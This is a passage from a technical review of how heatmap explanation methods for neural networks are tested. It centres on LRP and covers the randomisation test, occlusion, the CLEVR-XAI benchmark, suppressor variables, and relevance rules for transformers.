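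$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}}\right),$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the sizes of the sets. The expression comes from the Cauchy distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero. For $K = 10$ and sets of equal size it is about 3%. If there are 25 times as many small activations, it rises to 15%. Using activations from 1,000 images, Binder and colleagues estimated this probability at many layers of three trained networks and found it low. One reason is that in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 at least 30% of the activations are zero.

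A part of the image that strongly activates the intact layers will probably keep a strong influence on the output. But the theorem covers only one neuron, and Binder and colleagues extend it to whole heatmaps by observing that their examples fit. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the influence will be positive or negative. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a region that supported the class before randomisation may count against it afterwards. The argument therefore justifies expecting similar heatmaps if we ignore signs, but gives much less reason to expect them if we keep signs. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the test is most misleading when it uses absolute values.

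Their last argument applies to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, where each block of layers adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input. If we randomise a layer inside a block, the copy still gets through. Approximating the layers above the block as linear, Binder and colleagues split the output into two parts,

$$f(x) \approx A(x;\theta_R) + B(x),$$

where only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta_R$. For any explanation method that is linear in the function it explains, the heatmap splits the same way, and the part for $B$ should not change.

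They tested this on ResNet-34 by randomising one convolutional layer at a time. The 1,000 logits for an image still correlated clearly with their original values. For a layer in the last block, they also separated the relevance that had passed through the skip connection from the relevance through the weights. Randomisation changed the relevance through the weights a lot, but that relevance was the smaller part, and the whole heatmap looked nearly the same.

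This is a convincing argument against relying too heavily on the single-layer version of the test, since a network that still gives similar logits should get a similar heatmap. The cascading version is different because it starts at the output layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Once that layer's weights are random, each logit is a new random combination of features. The z-plus rule also failed on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

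### How far the reply reaches

Binder and colleagues (2022) wrote in the abstract of their preprint that people often overestimate the randomisation test and treat it as the sole criterion for choosing a method. They softened this claim in the published abstract, writing only that the test "can be overinterpreted if regarded as a primary criterion". In both versions, they conclude that the test is inadequate for ranking methods.

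That conclusion is well supported. Noise lowers the similarity score, and intact lower layers raise it by an amount that differs between networks and nobody has calculated. Without knowing what score a perfectly faithful heatmap would get, we cannot say whether a score of 0.3 is better than 0.5.

In their reply, Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the network's predictions and, with them, the explanation. They would keep the similarity score as "a binary test" of whether randomisation has any effect on the heatmap. The z-plus rule does badly even by this standard, because its SSIM is close to 1, which means the heatmap changes numerically but too little for a user to see.

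In the two-class network, changing the output weights moves the correct heatmap from (0.97, 0.03) to (0.07, 0.93), but the z-plus heatmap hardly changes. The arguments about intact lower layers do not explain this, because the hidden neurons respond to both inputs and have the same activation, so no input is ignored and no activation dominates. If the similarity came from the network, the correct heatmap should have stayed similar too.

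The stronger evidence against the z-plus rule does not involve random weights. Sixt and colleagues used one trained network throughout when they switched the explained class, and the rank-one theorem concerns products of non-negative matrices. This evidence also avoids another objection from Binder and colleagues, who consider a randomised network implausible and doubt that it tells us anything about using a fixed, well-trained model. Asking why a trained network gave a high score to one class and not another is an ordinary use of a heatmap. Parts of their reply still apply to the class-switching test. All classes share the same lower layers, so their heatmaps should agree on inputs that those layers ignore, and some similarity between classes is legitimate. But this is no reason to expect nearly identical heatmaps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

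The choice of rules also limits the reply from Binder and colleagues. For the VGG-16 heatmaps, they used the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule at the input, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers with $\gamma$ falling from 1.0 to 0.01, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. For ResNet-34, they used the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers and epsilon-LRP in the fully connected layer. Both are composites, whereas the strongest results against LRP concern the z-plus rule applied in every layer. The reply therefore works best as a defence of composites, whose heatmaps respond to randomisation but keep much of their structure.

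For composites, two explanations of the retained structure remain open. Binder and colleagues attribute it to what the lower layers detect, and Sixt and colleagues attribute it to lower-layer rules that can only rescale fixed local patterns. Both predict that the fish's outline survives. Deciding between them would require finding two upper parts of the network that depend on different details of the same small region, and checking whether the heatmap changes accordingly.

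### Signs and tasks

The sign problem came up before the main paper appeared. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random networks give explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded in *A Note about* by testing integrated gradients on handwritten digits. When they kept the signs of the scores, the method passed. Under each heatmap they printed the sum of its scores, which approximates the image's logit minus that of a black image. The main paper took up their concerns and reports rank correlations with and without signs.

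Much of the apparent failure of gradient times input, and so of LRP-0, therefore came from dropping the signs. Keeping the signs does not help the z-plus rule, because its heatmaps never contain both signs. The sum of a z-plus heatmap does respond to randomisation, since conservation ties it to the logit. Scaling the heatmap for display removes that information, but the sum is only one number and does not help to locate the evidence.

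Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's outcome also depends on the task. If an image contains one prominent object, a trained network relies on it, and a random network's heatmap may outline it too because the object has the strongest edges. The heatmaps then look similar because of the data, not necessarily because of the method. They built images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

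This is a fair warning about datasets with a single object per image, but it does not answer the criticism of guided backpropagation. Networks trained on different tasks differ in every layer, so a method that ignores the upper layers can still pass if the lower layers of the two networks detect different things. A single network with several classes is a harder case, because the difference between the classes lies in the upper layers.

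### Repairs to the test

One repair, proposed in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), changes the heatmap by making the labels compete. It uses the gradients of all the logits to set some of the heatmap's values to zero. Gradient times input and LRP then pass the randomisation test. Competition adds useful information about the other classes, but passing shows only that the final map depends on the weights. The paper also calls for gentler tests, since randomising a whole layer is a drastic change.

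Binder and colleagues would rather change the measurement by scoring only the inputs to which the network responds and leaving out relevance that passes through skip connections. Both changes would make the score more meaningful, but each must be adapted to the architecture, so the test would lose the generality that made it popular. They also suggest randomising from the bottom up, which removes the strong activations that otherwise persist. This would be a poor test of the z-plus rule, because it starts with the lower layers, whose influence on the heatmap is not in dispute. The rank-one theorem allows the lower layers to shape the heatmap and predicts that the upper ones lose their influence.

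Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), first in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and then in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the score, so a method gains less from being noisy. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, instead of comparing pairs of heatmaps. A method that returns pure noise should fail this version, because its output is equally complex before and after randomisation. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions make the test more reliable.

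Efficient MPRT solves the noise problem but gives up the cascade's most useful feature for judging LRP, the stages in which only the upper layers are random. After full randomisation, the random lower layers alone can make a heatmap more complex, so a method that depends on them and ignores the upper layers could pass. Detecting the fault that the rank-one theorem predicts still requires randomising the upper layers while leaving the lower ones unchanged.

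Whether a method passes can also depend on the score used. Rank correlation showed that SplitLRP was insensitive to the upper layers, but someone who reported only visual similarity could have concluded that it passed.

Researchers still use the 2018 procedure largely unchanged. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests a new image transformer by randomising its layers from the top and computing absolute rank and Pearson correlations between the heatmaps from before and after. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Unless the heatmaps are mostly noise, the result shows that they depend on the weights, but not that they highlight the right regions.

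## What occlusion, known answers and distractor variables show

The occlusion test checks more directly whether a heatmap highlights the right inputs. It leaves the network unchanged, hides the inputs the heatmap ranks highest, and measures how far the score falls.

### Hiding the highest-ranked regions

Binder and colleagues based their doubts about the randomisation test on a comparison of this kind. They made a blurred copy of each image, found the 30 small squares with the highest average relevance, and replaced them one by one with the matching squares from the copy. After each step they recorded the softmax score of the explained class. They judged a heatmap to be better if the score fell faster. With squares of 15×15 pixels, all 30 cover at most 13% of a 224×224 image, the usual input size for such networks.

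Binder and colleagues used the same three networks as for the randomisation test, with 1,000 ImageNet images. The score fell much faster with several LRP variants and guided backpropagation than with plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the supplement, they repeated the comparison with smaller squares, with 4,000 more ImageNet images, and with images from PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They report that LRP's lead over the gradient-based methods also appears on MSCOCO.

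Two of the three networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, use ReLUs, so gradient times input gives the same result as LRP-0 on them. The proof of that equality did not settle whether other LRP rules give better heatmaps. On this test the other rules do, at least for finding regions that affect the score.

But guided backpropagation also beat the gradients even though its heatmaps barely change with the class, which exposes a gap in the test. The two-class network with $A = 0.97x_1 + 0.03x_2$ and $B = 0.16x_1 + 0.84x_2$, and both inputs equal to 1, shows how this can happen. The z-plus rule ranks $x_1$ first for both classes. This is the best choice for A, because removing $x_1$ lowers the logit from 1 to 0.03. But it is the worst choice for B, because removing $x_1$ only lowers the logit to 0.84, while removing $x_2$ would lower it to 0.16. A test that only measured the logit for A would give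 the z-plus rule a perfect score.

The ImageNet test is in that situation because it explains one label per image. MSCOCO images contain several objects, but Binder and colleagues explained only the label with the highest prediction for each image, so a class-insensitive heatmap could do well there too. A test for class-insensitivity would have to explain a weaker label in the same image and check whether hiding its regions lowers that label's score more than the others.

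The choice of score adds a smaller problem, because LRP explains the logit but the softmax score also depends on the other classes. In the two-class network, removing $x_2$ lowers A's logit from 1 to 0.97, yet A's softmax score rises from 0.5 to 0.69 because B's logit falls much more. A test based on the softmax score can therefore rate a method lower for correctly reporting a small contribution to the logit.

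Like other removal tests, occlusion may also produce images unlike the training data. Binder and colleagues concede this and add that results depend on how a region is hidden. They chose blurring because it keeps the colours and removes only texture, so the patches stand out less than random ones would. Every method is tested with the same blur, so unusual images alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The blur may still favour some methods. It changes edges and texture a lot but smooth areas hardly at all, so a heatmap that follows edges will always select squares that the blur alters. If a network relied on a smooth area such as sky, the test would barely detect it.

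### A benchmark with known answers

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, avoid altered images by using a task in which the location of the evidence is known in advance. They point out that the usual remedy for implausible images, retraining the network on occluded ones, means testing a different network from the one in use. All three worked at Fraunhofer HHI, so this is the Berlin group's most direct experimental defence of LRP.

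The CLEVR-XAI benchmark contains 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each showing three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" In 39,761 of the questions, the answer depends on a single object, and the program that draws the scene supplies that object's exact outline. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations. Objects often overlap, which makes it harder for a network to recognise shapes from the empty space around them.

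Arras and her co-authors trained a relation network, an architecture designed for such questions. It answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly. They explained only correct answers and scored each heatmap in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the target's outline. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the top-ranked K pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains. The last column of the table gives the mass accuracy when any object counts as correct.

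| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best variant | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The best LRP variant used the z-plus rule in every hidden layer and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule for the pixels, which is the configuration recommended for deep Taylor decomposition and covered by the rank-one theorem. A composite with epsilon-LRP in the last three layers did equally well or slightly worse, and using epsilon-LRP in all the fully connected layers did consistently worse. Epsilon-LRP throughout the network performed very poorly, as expected, since it nearly equals gradient times input.

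The exact scores should be read with some caution. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best result on the same questions they used to choose it. For mass accuracy, the best-scoring combinations squared the relevances, which turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1, so the score of 0.85 isn't the share of the original relevance that lies on the target.

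Image encoding also matters. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the grey background had non-zero values and could receive relevance from gradient times input. Arras and colleagues expect that centring the values around zero would have improved that method's score. Integrated gradients reached only 0.27 with a black reference image and 0.71 with a reference filled with the average colour. That average is grey, so the background differs little from the reference and can get little relevance. The method's 0.97 in the last column depends heavily on this choice of reference.

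LRP's lead still appears real. When the researchers used the same settings on the harder questions, LRP scored 0.82 for the objects that a question singles out, and integrated gradients scored 0.67.

One could also object that the outline is based on the question, while the network might use evidence outside it. An object's shadow, for example, lies outside the outline but could help to identify the object's shape. Arras and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 0.87, so the assumption that the network relies on the outlined object seems sound for most questions.

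### The same heatmap for a wrong answer

These results appear to contradict Sixt and colleagues' finding that z-plus heatmaps do not depend on the upper layers. Arras and colleagues suggest that the convergence may only matter in very deep networks, whereas theirs had 12 layers. They also argue that similar heatmaps for different classes are unsurprising in an image classifier, because it processes the image the same way for every class until the last layer. The two-class network is a counterexample to this second argument, because its classes share all their hidden neurons and yet the correct heatmaps rank the inputs in opposite orders.

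Sixt and Landgraf tested the first suggestion by training the same architecture to 93.47% accuracy. They made 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for correct answers and compared each with two others, one for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "sphere" for "cube") and one for a different question about the same image. The heatmaps for the wrong answers looked the same as the originals, while those for different questions highlighted other objects. Average differences were small in both comparisons because most of each image is background, but changing the question moved about ten times as many pixels from one end of the scale to the other as changing the answer did.

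Both findings can be true because the question and the answer enter the calculation at different points. The convolutional layers reduce the image to an 8×8 grid of features. The network forms all 64 × 64 pairs of grid positions, attaches a vector encoding the question to each pair, and passes the pairs through its fully connected layers, so the question affects the activations. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the question vector matches the features of the object the question is about better than those of other objects, so more relevance flows to that object.

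The answer, by contrast, only determines which output neuron the backward pass starts from. In the extreme case, if a question switched off every neuron except those connected to the target, relevance from any answer could reach only the target. The heatmap would then highlight the right object but contain no information about why the network output "cube".

The benchmark can't detect when a heatmap fails to distinguish between answers, because all the possible answers to one of its simple questions depend on the same object. If the question is what a tiny cyan sphere is made of, faithful heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber" should both highlight the sphere, so a highlight that stays there for the wrong answer is not a fault. But a bright reflection that supports "metal" should count against "rubber", so the signs or details of the heatmap should change with the answer, and in z-plus heatmaps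 they don't.

The check also addresses Arras and colleagues' suggestion about depth, since it used the architecture that suggestion concerned. Sixt and Landgraf warn that the z-plus heatmap would look the same as before if someone retrained the last layers for a new task, or altered them so that the network output "sphere" instead of "cube".

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Occlusion and known answers both test whether a heatmap highlights the inputs the network relies on. A heatmap that passes these tests perfectly can still mislead a reader, because a network may rely on an input that contains no information about the prediction target.

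Suppose a microphone records a voice $s$ together with a hum $d$, and a second microphone records only the hum. The inputs are $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, and a network that outputs $x_1 - x_2 = s$ recovers the voice exactly. The hum is a distractor. On its own, $x_2$ contains no information about $s$, but the network needs $x_2$ to remove the hum from $x_1$.

The network is linear, so the relevance LRP-0 gives each input is its weight times its value. With $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, the inputs are 6 and 5, and their relevances are 6 and −5. In the table, the voice stays at 1 and the hum varies.

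| Hum $d$ | Inputs | Output | LRP-0 heatmap | Signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (6, 5) | 1 | (6, −5) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| −3 | (−2, −3) | 1 | (−2, 3) | (1, 0) |

The voice and the output are the same in every row, but the heatmap changes with the hum. In the last row, the microphone that records the voice gets negative relevance, and the one that doesn't gets positive relevance.

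Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use this two-input network to argue that LRP and several related methods fail even for linear models. They split the input vector into a signal part $\mathbf{s} = (s, 0)$ and a distractor part $\mathbf{d} = (d, d)$, so that the LRP-0 heatmap becomes

$$\mathbf{w} \odot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w} \odot \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w} \odot \mathbf{d},$$

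where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a hum of 5 the two parts are (1, 0) and (5, −5). The second part sums to zero and disappears in the forward pass, but the heatmap displays its entries separately. The paper blames these leftover terms for the noisy look of LRP-0 heatmaps, which gives a second possible cause besides shattered gradients.

This is also why weights are a poor guide to the signal. To remove the hum, the weight vector must be perpendicular to the direction in which the hum moves the inputs. If the hum reached the second microphone at twice the strength, the best weights would change from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5), although the voice would still affect only $x_1$.

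In the first row of the table, the z-plus rule returns (1, 0) only because the second input has a negative weight, so the rule drops its contribution. Suppose instead that the first input is $x_1 = s - d + 5$, the second is still $d$, and the network outputs $x_1 + x_2 - 5 = s$. With $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 4 and 2, and z-plus splits the relevance into 0.67 and 0.33. With $d = 4$, the inputs are 2 and 4, and the split is 0.33 and 0.67. The second input now gets most of the relevance, although it contains no signal. Both inputs are positive and the bias is negative, so the example meets the conditions of deep Taylor decomposition.

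### Learning the signal from data

No rule that looks only at the weights and one input can solve this problem, because neither reveals which part of the input is signal. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal from many examples. For a linear neuron with output $y$, they look for the direction in which the inputs vary along with the output,

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[\mathbf{x}, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

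where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the output. In the example, $x_2$ does not vary with the voice at all, so $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$. The method, PatternAttribution, then assigns the relevances $\mathbf{w} \odot \mathbf{a}\,y$, which are the values in the last column of the table.

In deep Taylor decomposition, this amounts to learning the root point from the data, which the theory's own rules do not use. The root point for the first row is (5, 5), a sensible comparison because it is the recording with the voice removed and the hum left in.

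A ReLU neuron needs to filter out distractors only when it is active, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate its direction from the examples that activate it:

$$\mathbf{a}_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[\mathbf{x}y] - \mathbb{E}_+[\mathbf{x}]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbb{E}_+[\mathbf{x}y] - \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbb{E}_+[\mathbf{x}]\,\mathbb{E}[y]} .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_+$ averages over those examples and $\mathbb{E}$ over all of them. The denominator scales the result so that $\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{a}_+ = 1$. The backward pass is an ordinary gradient computation with every weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ replaced by $\mathbf{w} \odot \mathbf{a}_+$. For VGG-16, estimating the directions took three to four hours on four GPUs, and each heatmap after that required no more computation than a gradient.

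An experiment on VGG-16 tested whether distractors matter in real networks. It subtracted the estimated signal from a neuron's input and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. In the higher layers, the direction of the weights did little better than a random direction, while the learned directions removed much more of the information about the output. This suggests that much of what these neurons do is cancel distractors.

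An occlusion test gave a consistent result. The researchers replaced 9×9 patches with their average colour, starting with the most relevant, and the score fell fastest for PatternAttribution by a large margin. LRP-0 came next, slightly ahead of the $w^2$ rule. The simpler estimate $\mathbf{a}$ solves the microphone example perfectly but did worse than both in the deep network, so giving the right answer for a linear model evidently doesn't guarantee good attributions in a deep one.

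PatternAttribution doesn't solve every problem either. When Sixt and colleagues tested for convergence, it was among the methods whose heatmaps became insensitive to the upper layers. Removing distractors at each neuron therefore doesn't ensure that a method preserves information about the class across layers.

### Suppressor variables and the meaning of "important"

Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction in combination with other inputs. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, propose that a heatmap should mark an input as important only if it is associated with the target. They work out what popular methods do in a slightly more realistic version of the example.

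In their version the first input is the class, +1 or −1, plus noise. The second is pure noise, correlated with the noise in the first. If the noise terms have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, the best possible classifier has weights in the proportion

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2} .$$

Whenever the noise is correlated, the best classifier uses the suppressor, so any method that derives relevance from the weights will assign relevance to it. LRP-0 does this here because it multiplies these weights by the inputs.

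Wilming and colleagues also apply the calculation to the occlusion test. They model the removal of an input by setting its weight to zero and compute how much the mean squared error grows. With $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = 1$, $c = 0.8$ and the weights scaled to length 1, removing the first input raises the error by 1.12 and removing the suppressor raises it by 0.39, so the suppressor also counts as important under occlusion. In the microphone example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 5, which exactly matches the LRP-0 relevances of 6 and −5. Occlusion results therefore cannot settle whether highlighting a suppressor is a mistake.

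*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in experiments on synthetic data. LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and several unrelated methods all failed to reject the suppressors. The paper adds that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) also lists LRP among the methods that credit suppressors and describes the consequences for users. An expert may distrust a good model because its heatmap highlights something known to be irrelevant. An analyst may conclude that a model bases its decisions on an attribute that it only uses to remove related variation from other inputs. Someone who changes a highlighted factor in the real world, hoping to change the outcome, may achieve nothing.

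LRP's defenders reasonably reply that a heatmap should describe the network, not the world. The network does subtract $x_2$, so if the second microphone failed and recorded silence, the output would jump from 1 to 6. The LRP-0 heatmap of (6, −5) shows this dependence, while the PatternAttribution heatmap of (1, 0) does not. If the goal is faithfulness, LRP-0 is right in this example.

Kindermans and colleagues allow for this view when they distinguish the function a network computes from the signal it extracts. Their claim that LRP gives the wrong answer for a linear model holds only if the goal is to show the signal's contribution. Wilming and colleagues call their proposed definition of importance tentative, and it also has difficulties. If the target is +1 when two random signs agree and −1 when they differ, neither sign alone is associated with the target, so neither could count as important,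 although together they determine it completely.

Whether a heatmap should highlight suppressor variables depends on its purpose. An engineer who asks what would happen if a sensor failed needs to know about them. But highlighting them will mislead a researcher who trains a network on brain scans to learn which regions a disease affects, because a region that only helps to cancel noise can receive as high a score as a diseased one. Many published studies use LRP as this researcher does, and even a heatmap that is perfectly faithful to the network doesn't justify their conclusions.

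### A suspicion confirmed by editing the image

The horse classifier from the first section shows what is needed to draw a reliable conclusion from a heatmap. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that LRP heatmaps for some horse photographs in PASCAL VOC put much of the relevance on the lower left corner, where the tag was. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag.

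The heatmaps alone did not show whether the classifier used the tag as evidence for "horse" or used that corner of the image to correct for something else, as the second microphone corrects for the hum. Wilming and colleagues point out that explanation methods do not distinguish between these cases. Counting the tags showed that they were associated with horses in the data, and editing the images showed how the classifier used them. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it reported a horse.

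This is probably the best-known success of LRP, and the heatmaps contributed to it by drawing attention to a corner that nobody had thought to check. However, the model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local features of the image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. It has no deep stack of ReLU layers in which gradients could shatter or z-plus heatmaps could converge, so LRP's success here is weak evidence about its heatmaps for the networks that the critics studied.

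## Whether the criticisms hold for transformer rules

The proofs so far concern networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers also multiply computed quantities by each other, apply softmax inside the network, and divide by numbers that depend on the input, so the equality between epsilon-LRP and gradient times input doesn't apply to them as stated. The Berlin group has developed new rules for these operations, and some of the earlier criticisms apply to them too.

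### What attention and normalisation add

A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word, or patch of an image) as a vector. In an attention layer, token $j$ collects information from the other tokens:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(q_{kj})} .$$

The value vector $v_i$ contains the information that token $i$ contributes to the output $y_j$. The score $q_{ij}$ is the dot product of a query vector from token $j$ and a key vector from token $i$, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Each term of $y_j$ is an attention weight times a value vector, and both depend on the input. Gradient times input counts such products twice. For $3 \times 4 = 12$, it assigns 12 to each factor, for a total of 24.

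Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so making the vector larger barely changes the output. A simplified version without the mean shows the effect. If we divide the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, the first output is 0.6. Gradient times input assigns 0.384 to the first entry and −0.384 to the second, so the relevance sums to zero. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues prove that, for layer normalisation, gradient times input passes on only the fraction

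$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

of the relevance, where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$, this is about a millionth.

The activation functions are less of a problem. Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. LRP passes relevance through GELU unchanged. Ancona and colleagues showed that this amounts to replacing the activation's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, which is $\Phi(z)$ for GELU. This ratio stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot grow without bound as it does for the sigmoid. Early LRP code for transformers left out this pass-through rule, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

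### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues' method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. An attention layer is then an ordinary linear layer, and LRP-0 applies:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_k p_{kj}\,v_k}\,R(y_j),$$

separately for each entry of the vectors. All the relevance goes to the values, and none goes to the queries and keys. The method also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant.

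Both changes restore conservation, apart from the relevance that goes to biases, but they do so by leaving out real influences. In the normalisation example, CP-LRP assigns the whole 0.6 to the first entry and nothing to the second, whereas gradient times input gives the second entry a negative score. The negative sign is correct because the second entry makes the divisor larger, and setting it to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

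Ali and colleagues replaced all the words of a text with an "unknown" marker, restored the words in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847 and CP-LRP 0.908, where higher is better. The normalisation rule alone scored 0.907 and the attention rule alone 0.855, so almost all of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone scored 0.911, slightly worse than gradient times input at 0.920.

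### AttnLRP: propagating through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP cannot explain why a token received attention. Their method splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For attention this gives

$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_c \frac{p_{ij}\,v_{ic}}{2\,y_{jc}}\,R(y_{jc}),$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors, and the values together get the other half. The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the scores:

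$$R(q_{ij}) = q_{ij}\Big(R(p_{ij}) - p_{ij}\sum_k R(p_{kj})\Big).$$

Each score is itself a product, so its relevance is again split equally, between the query and the key.

A small example shows how the rules differ. A query token attends to two others, one with a score of 1.10 and a value of 4, and one with a score and value of 0. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3.

| Method | Query token | First token | Second token | Sum |
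|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 3.82 | 0 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 0.21 | 1.71 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Effect of setting the token's vector to zero | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

AttnLRP gives the query some relevance, while CP-LRP gives it none, even though removing the query would make the weights equal and lower the output to 2. The missing 1.09 goes to a constant term, because a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat this term like a bias. Strict conservation was harmful when they tried two earlier approaches that enforce it at the softmax. The relevances in a language model reached about $10^{15}$, and the heatmap looked like random noise.

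AttnLRP's rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, and Sixt and Landgraf's criticism that the theory leaves the choice of root point too free also applies to them. The rules may still work well, but the theory does not determine them. For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues expand around the actual input and let the constant term absorb relevance. For normalisation, they reject that point because the constant term would absorb nearly all the relevance, and they expand around zero without a constant term. With their example values, a variance of 1 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000. The linear approximation therefore predicts outputs about 1,000 times too large, and the rule gives sensible relevances only because it divides by the same approximation.

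### Gradient times input on an altered network

The link with gradients survives in a modified form. Ali and colleagues show that nobody needs to program CP-LRP's rules separately. One marks the attention weights and the divisors as constants, so that the software does not differentiate through them, and then computes gradient times input as usual. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the substitutions for the main parts of a transformer:

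| Operation | What the backward pass differentiates |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Input minus its mean, divided by a constant |
| GELU | Input times a constant $\Phi(z)$ |
| Attention, as in CP-LRP | Values times constant weights |
| Product of two quantities | Half the product, with the other half constant |

The argument from the ReLU proof also applies here, except that the chain rule uses altered slopes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this formulation to score each input variable's importance in a forecasting model.

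If the linear layers use LRP-0 and the activations follow the table, holding the attention weights, divisors and activation factors constant turns the whole transformer into a linear function of its input vectors. A CP-LRP heatmap splits that function exactly into its terms. It correctly shows what each token would contribute if those quantities stayed fixed, but it leaves out how the tokens determined them.

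Several objections to gradient times input therefore carry over, though this is inferred from the formulas rather than shown by experiment. The implicit reference is still zero, which for a language model is a vector that usually corresponds to no word. A network that is already linear gets the same heatmap as before, so suppressor variables still receive relevance. AttnLRP also has a form of saturation caused by the softmax. If the first token's score in the example were 10 instead of 1.10, almost all the attention would go to that token and the output would be close to 4. The query would get a relevance below 0.001, although setting it to zero would halve the output. CP-LRP doesn't fix this, because it always gives the query zero relevance through this path.

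### Convergence in vision transformers

The rank-one theorem, which explains why z-plus heatmaps look nearly the same for every class, requires non-negative matrices. AttnLRP uses epsilon-LRP for the linear layers of language models, and CP-LRP uses LRP-0. Both rules keep negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't cover them. As with other signed rules, falling outside the theorem doesn't prove that the heatmaps depend on the class.

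For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found epsilon-LRP too noisy and switched to the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Because activations in a transformer can be negative, they use a version that depends on the sign of the neuron's total $z_k$:

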